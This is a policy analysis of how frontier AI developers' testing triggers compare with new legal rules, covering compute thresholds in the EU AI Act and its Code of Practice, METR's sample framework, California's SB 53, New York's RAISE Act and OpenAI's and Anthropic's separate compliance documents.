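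Employees can do some of the same checking. Someone at Anthropic who saw a measurement of 4.5x and no sign of testing would have known that the company was breaking its rule, whereas someone who thinks a new model is significantly better can only dispute a manager's judgment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. SaferAI's study scored it 90% for this. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but made no commitment against retaliation in its framework, and Google DeepMind scored 0%. The numbers were therefore a stronger safeguard at Anthropic than what the public could see of them would suggest, because the people who could see the measurements also had a safe way to object.

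Outside evaluators have less protection. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies promised to let third parties write up their findings without interference or suppression. All twelve scored 0%.

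## Do new laws put fixed numbers back?

Governments have begun to turn parts of the voluntary frameworks into law. In the European Union, California and New York, the rules for the most advanced models apply once training has taken more than a set number of operations. This number is a coverage threshold, which determines which models a law covers, rather than an evaluation trigger, which determines when a developer has to test a covered model again.

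Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations and, a year later, another with 4 × 10^26. The second took 20 times as much compute, enough to set off any of the companies' old triggers several months before training ended. That increase doesn't cross the law's threshold, because both models are above it.

### The EU's two compute figures

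The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The figure counts raw compute, so outsiders can apply it roughly using public estimates, and it doesn't change as models grow. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the rules, SaferAI's founder described 10^25 as the scale of GPT-4 or greater. He said the experts who chaired the drafting of the code had publicly suggested raising the figure to 10^26. That would exempt smaller models from the rules but wouldn't change how often developers had to test larger ones.

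The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include a second figure, one-third, which determines who is responsible for a modified model and does not trigger an evaluation. If another company modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into training the original, the Commission will generally treat that company as the provider of the modified model. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training.

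It doesn't apply when the original provider does the same work. Under the guidelines, as quoted in the November edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), anything a provider develops from one large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle, "rather than giving rise to new models". OpenAI could use as much compute for post-training as it had for pretraining, and the Commission would still consider the result the same model. Providers must assess a model throughout its lifecycle, so this isn't the serious gap it would be if the EU required tests only for new models.

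### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

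Companies that sign the Code must run quick evaluations, which can be automated, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to answer or the tools a model can use. It sets no values for these, so a company could run the evaluations after every 2x increase in compute, after every 10x increase, or on a schedule that doesn't depend on compute. But it must describe and justify its choice in its framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind never did for the size of their original multiples.

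A company must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. Possible causes include further post-training, new tools, more computation at answer time, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. A compute multiple would miss most of these. If the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

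The company must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for a new assessment. Mowshowitz had suggested much the same to OpenAI in April 2025. The Code doesn't require these conditions to be very precise, though.

The clearest fixed number is six months. Companies must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment, for models among their most capable on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. No update is required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Companies can also reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy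 had no such exceptions to its six-month limit.

| EU rule | What it determines | Fixed number | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | Which models the strictest duties cover | 10^25 operations | Whether to argue for an exception |
| Commission's guidelines on modified models | When another company becomes the provider | One-third of the original training compute | How much compute to use |
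| Code: quick evaluations | When to run light tests | None | The trigger points, with a justification |
| Code: full assessment after a change | When to reassess a model | None | Whether the change is material |
| Code: updated report | When to reassess the most capable models on the market | Six months | Whether an exception applies |
| Code: framework review | When to review the framework itself | 12 months | Whether problems call for an earlier review |

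The Code does more to check the company's judgment than to replace it. According to Samwald and colleagues, a company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also keep track of its key risk decisions and provide that information on request. An official could therefore ask who decided that an update was immaterial, and why. The public gets much less, because companies must publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

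### A sample framework with a 2x trigger

A company could satisfy the Code and still commit to a number. METR showed how in the August 2025 edition of its sample framework, a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. The developer promises quick evaluations at trigger points "such as at each two-fold increase in effective compute". The other trigger points are:

- after each phase of post-training
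- before giving more teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools or other abilities
- before using the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

Staff can recognise most of these triggers without measuring anything. Several happen before release, so the template would cover the internal models for which the companies' voluntary rules are loosest. Like the 2x rule in OpenAI's first framework, the compute trigger covers growth during a long training run, which might not involve any of the other events.

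The template also has some of the old weaknesses. The clause doesn't define effective compute, and instead of giving reasons for the trigger points, METR left a note telling the developer to add them. In the November edition, METR wrote that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. That edition also changed "such as" to "including", which makes it harder to read the 2x as just an example.

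METR wrote its first edition in April 2025 to match the third draft of the Code. METR listed possible milestones and recommended two: each doubling of effective compute, and the point before a model starts running significant internal operations. At each milestone, the developer would also ask whether the model might foreseeably reach a higher level of risk before the next one. This check serves as a safety buffer without a fixed size.

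When METR revised the template to match the final Code, it listed "Reduced specificity of trigger points" among the changes caused by differences between the two texts. So the EU's drafters seem to have loosened their rule in the same year that OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their compute multiples.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain would come under the law after another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The full set of duties applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

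California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves that judgment to the developer, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, so the law requires testing only indirectly, as Anthropic's current policy does.

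SB 53 also covers models that only staff use. A clause that METR quotes requires frameworks to describe how the developer reviews its assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". By default, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, but they can set "another reasonable schedule" of their own.

SB 53's biggest change is that large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework promised a test at every 4x increase in compute could be breaking the law if it missed one, but a violation would be very hard to prove if the framework only promised to test "as appropriate". The law therefore makes a numerical trigger more valuable to the public but riskier for the developer, and a cautious lawyer would probably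 advise against including one.

California's SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework. This would have helped in 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their compute multiples without explanation. The law protects certain employees who report violations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and adds a state office to oversee developers. The act sets no multiple of compute after which a developer must test again. The office could still help by asking developers to defend their decisions about which changes were minor.

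Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The annual requirement applies to audits, not tests, so a developer could pass an audit without testing on any fixed schedule. As with voluntary audits, how much an auditor can establish will depend on how specific the developer's written rule is.

### Separate documents for the law

Developers now have a reason to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones, and OpenAI has done so openly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It covers the models that those laws cover, so it relies on their compute thresholds. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

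The two documents can therefore cover different models. A small model distilled from a larger one might fall below the legal thresholds but be good enough at hacking to need tests under the Preparedness Framework. A very large model would need an assessment under the legal framework even if it had no plausible chance of reaching a new level of danger.

OpenAI promises to run automated tests on the models it covers before deployment, much as it does in the Preparedness Framework. Its wording on later tests is looser than the Code's.

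| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Quick evaluations | Companies "will" conduct them | OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct them |
| Trigger points | Company defines and justifies them | May include an updated model's release, or reason to believe that its risks have materially changed |
| Every six months | Send an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
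| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, tendencies or tools | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for a coming model | Company "will" release a more capable one within a month | OpenAI "plans" to release one within a month |

The changes in the last three rows are small, but each gives OpenAI more discretion. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI connects a model to new tools six months after its last report, and the model's underlying capabilities stay the same. OpenAI's wording could let it use the exception for an unchanged model, which the Code wouldn't allow in this case. The Code would still bind OpenAI as a signatory, and the full framework it gives the AI Office may be stricter than the public summary. But the public can't see the full framework, and the summary gives neither a compute multiple nor a justification for its trigger points.

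The legal document does add a fixed interval that the Preparedness Framework lacks. Every six months, OpenAI must at least consider whether its reports on its most capable models are out of date. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for any material change to the legal document, but this promise doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic makes a similar division in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which leaves legal definitions such as SB 53's to "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic published one for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025.

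The legal triggers that apply to Anthropic measure different things from its voluntary one. California's trigger is a substantial modification to a model, while the trigger in Anthropic's policy is a significant increase in a model's capability. A change in training that uses little compute might greatly improve a model at one dangerous task, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it met neither trigger. The EU's trigger is better suited to this case because it depends on whether the change undermines the argument that the model is safe.

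Anthropic's six-monthly Risk Reports cover every public model, including those that haven't changed, whereas the EU's six-month rule covers only the most capable models and has exceptions. But the EU requires a company to complete its assessment before releasing a materially changed model, and to base its six-monthly update on a full assessment.

Anthropic writes in the same policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. None of these laws gives third parties that role before a release. The developer still decides first, and a regulator or auditor may review the decision later.

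The influence of the EU's rules on Google is easiest to see in its voluntary framework. In version 3.1, the condition that a gain could undermine Google's case for accepting a model's risks is very close to the Code's test, and the yearly review of the framework matches the Code's 12 months. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the Code's six-month update. Because Google signed the Code, the six-month update restores a fixed interval of the kind Google dropped in February 2025, but only for its most capable models on the market and with the Code's exceptions.
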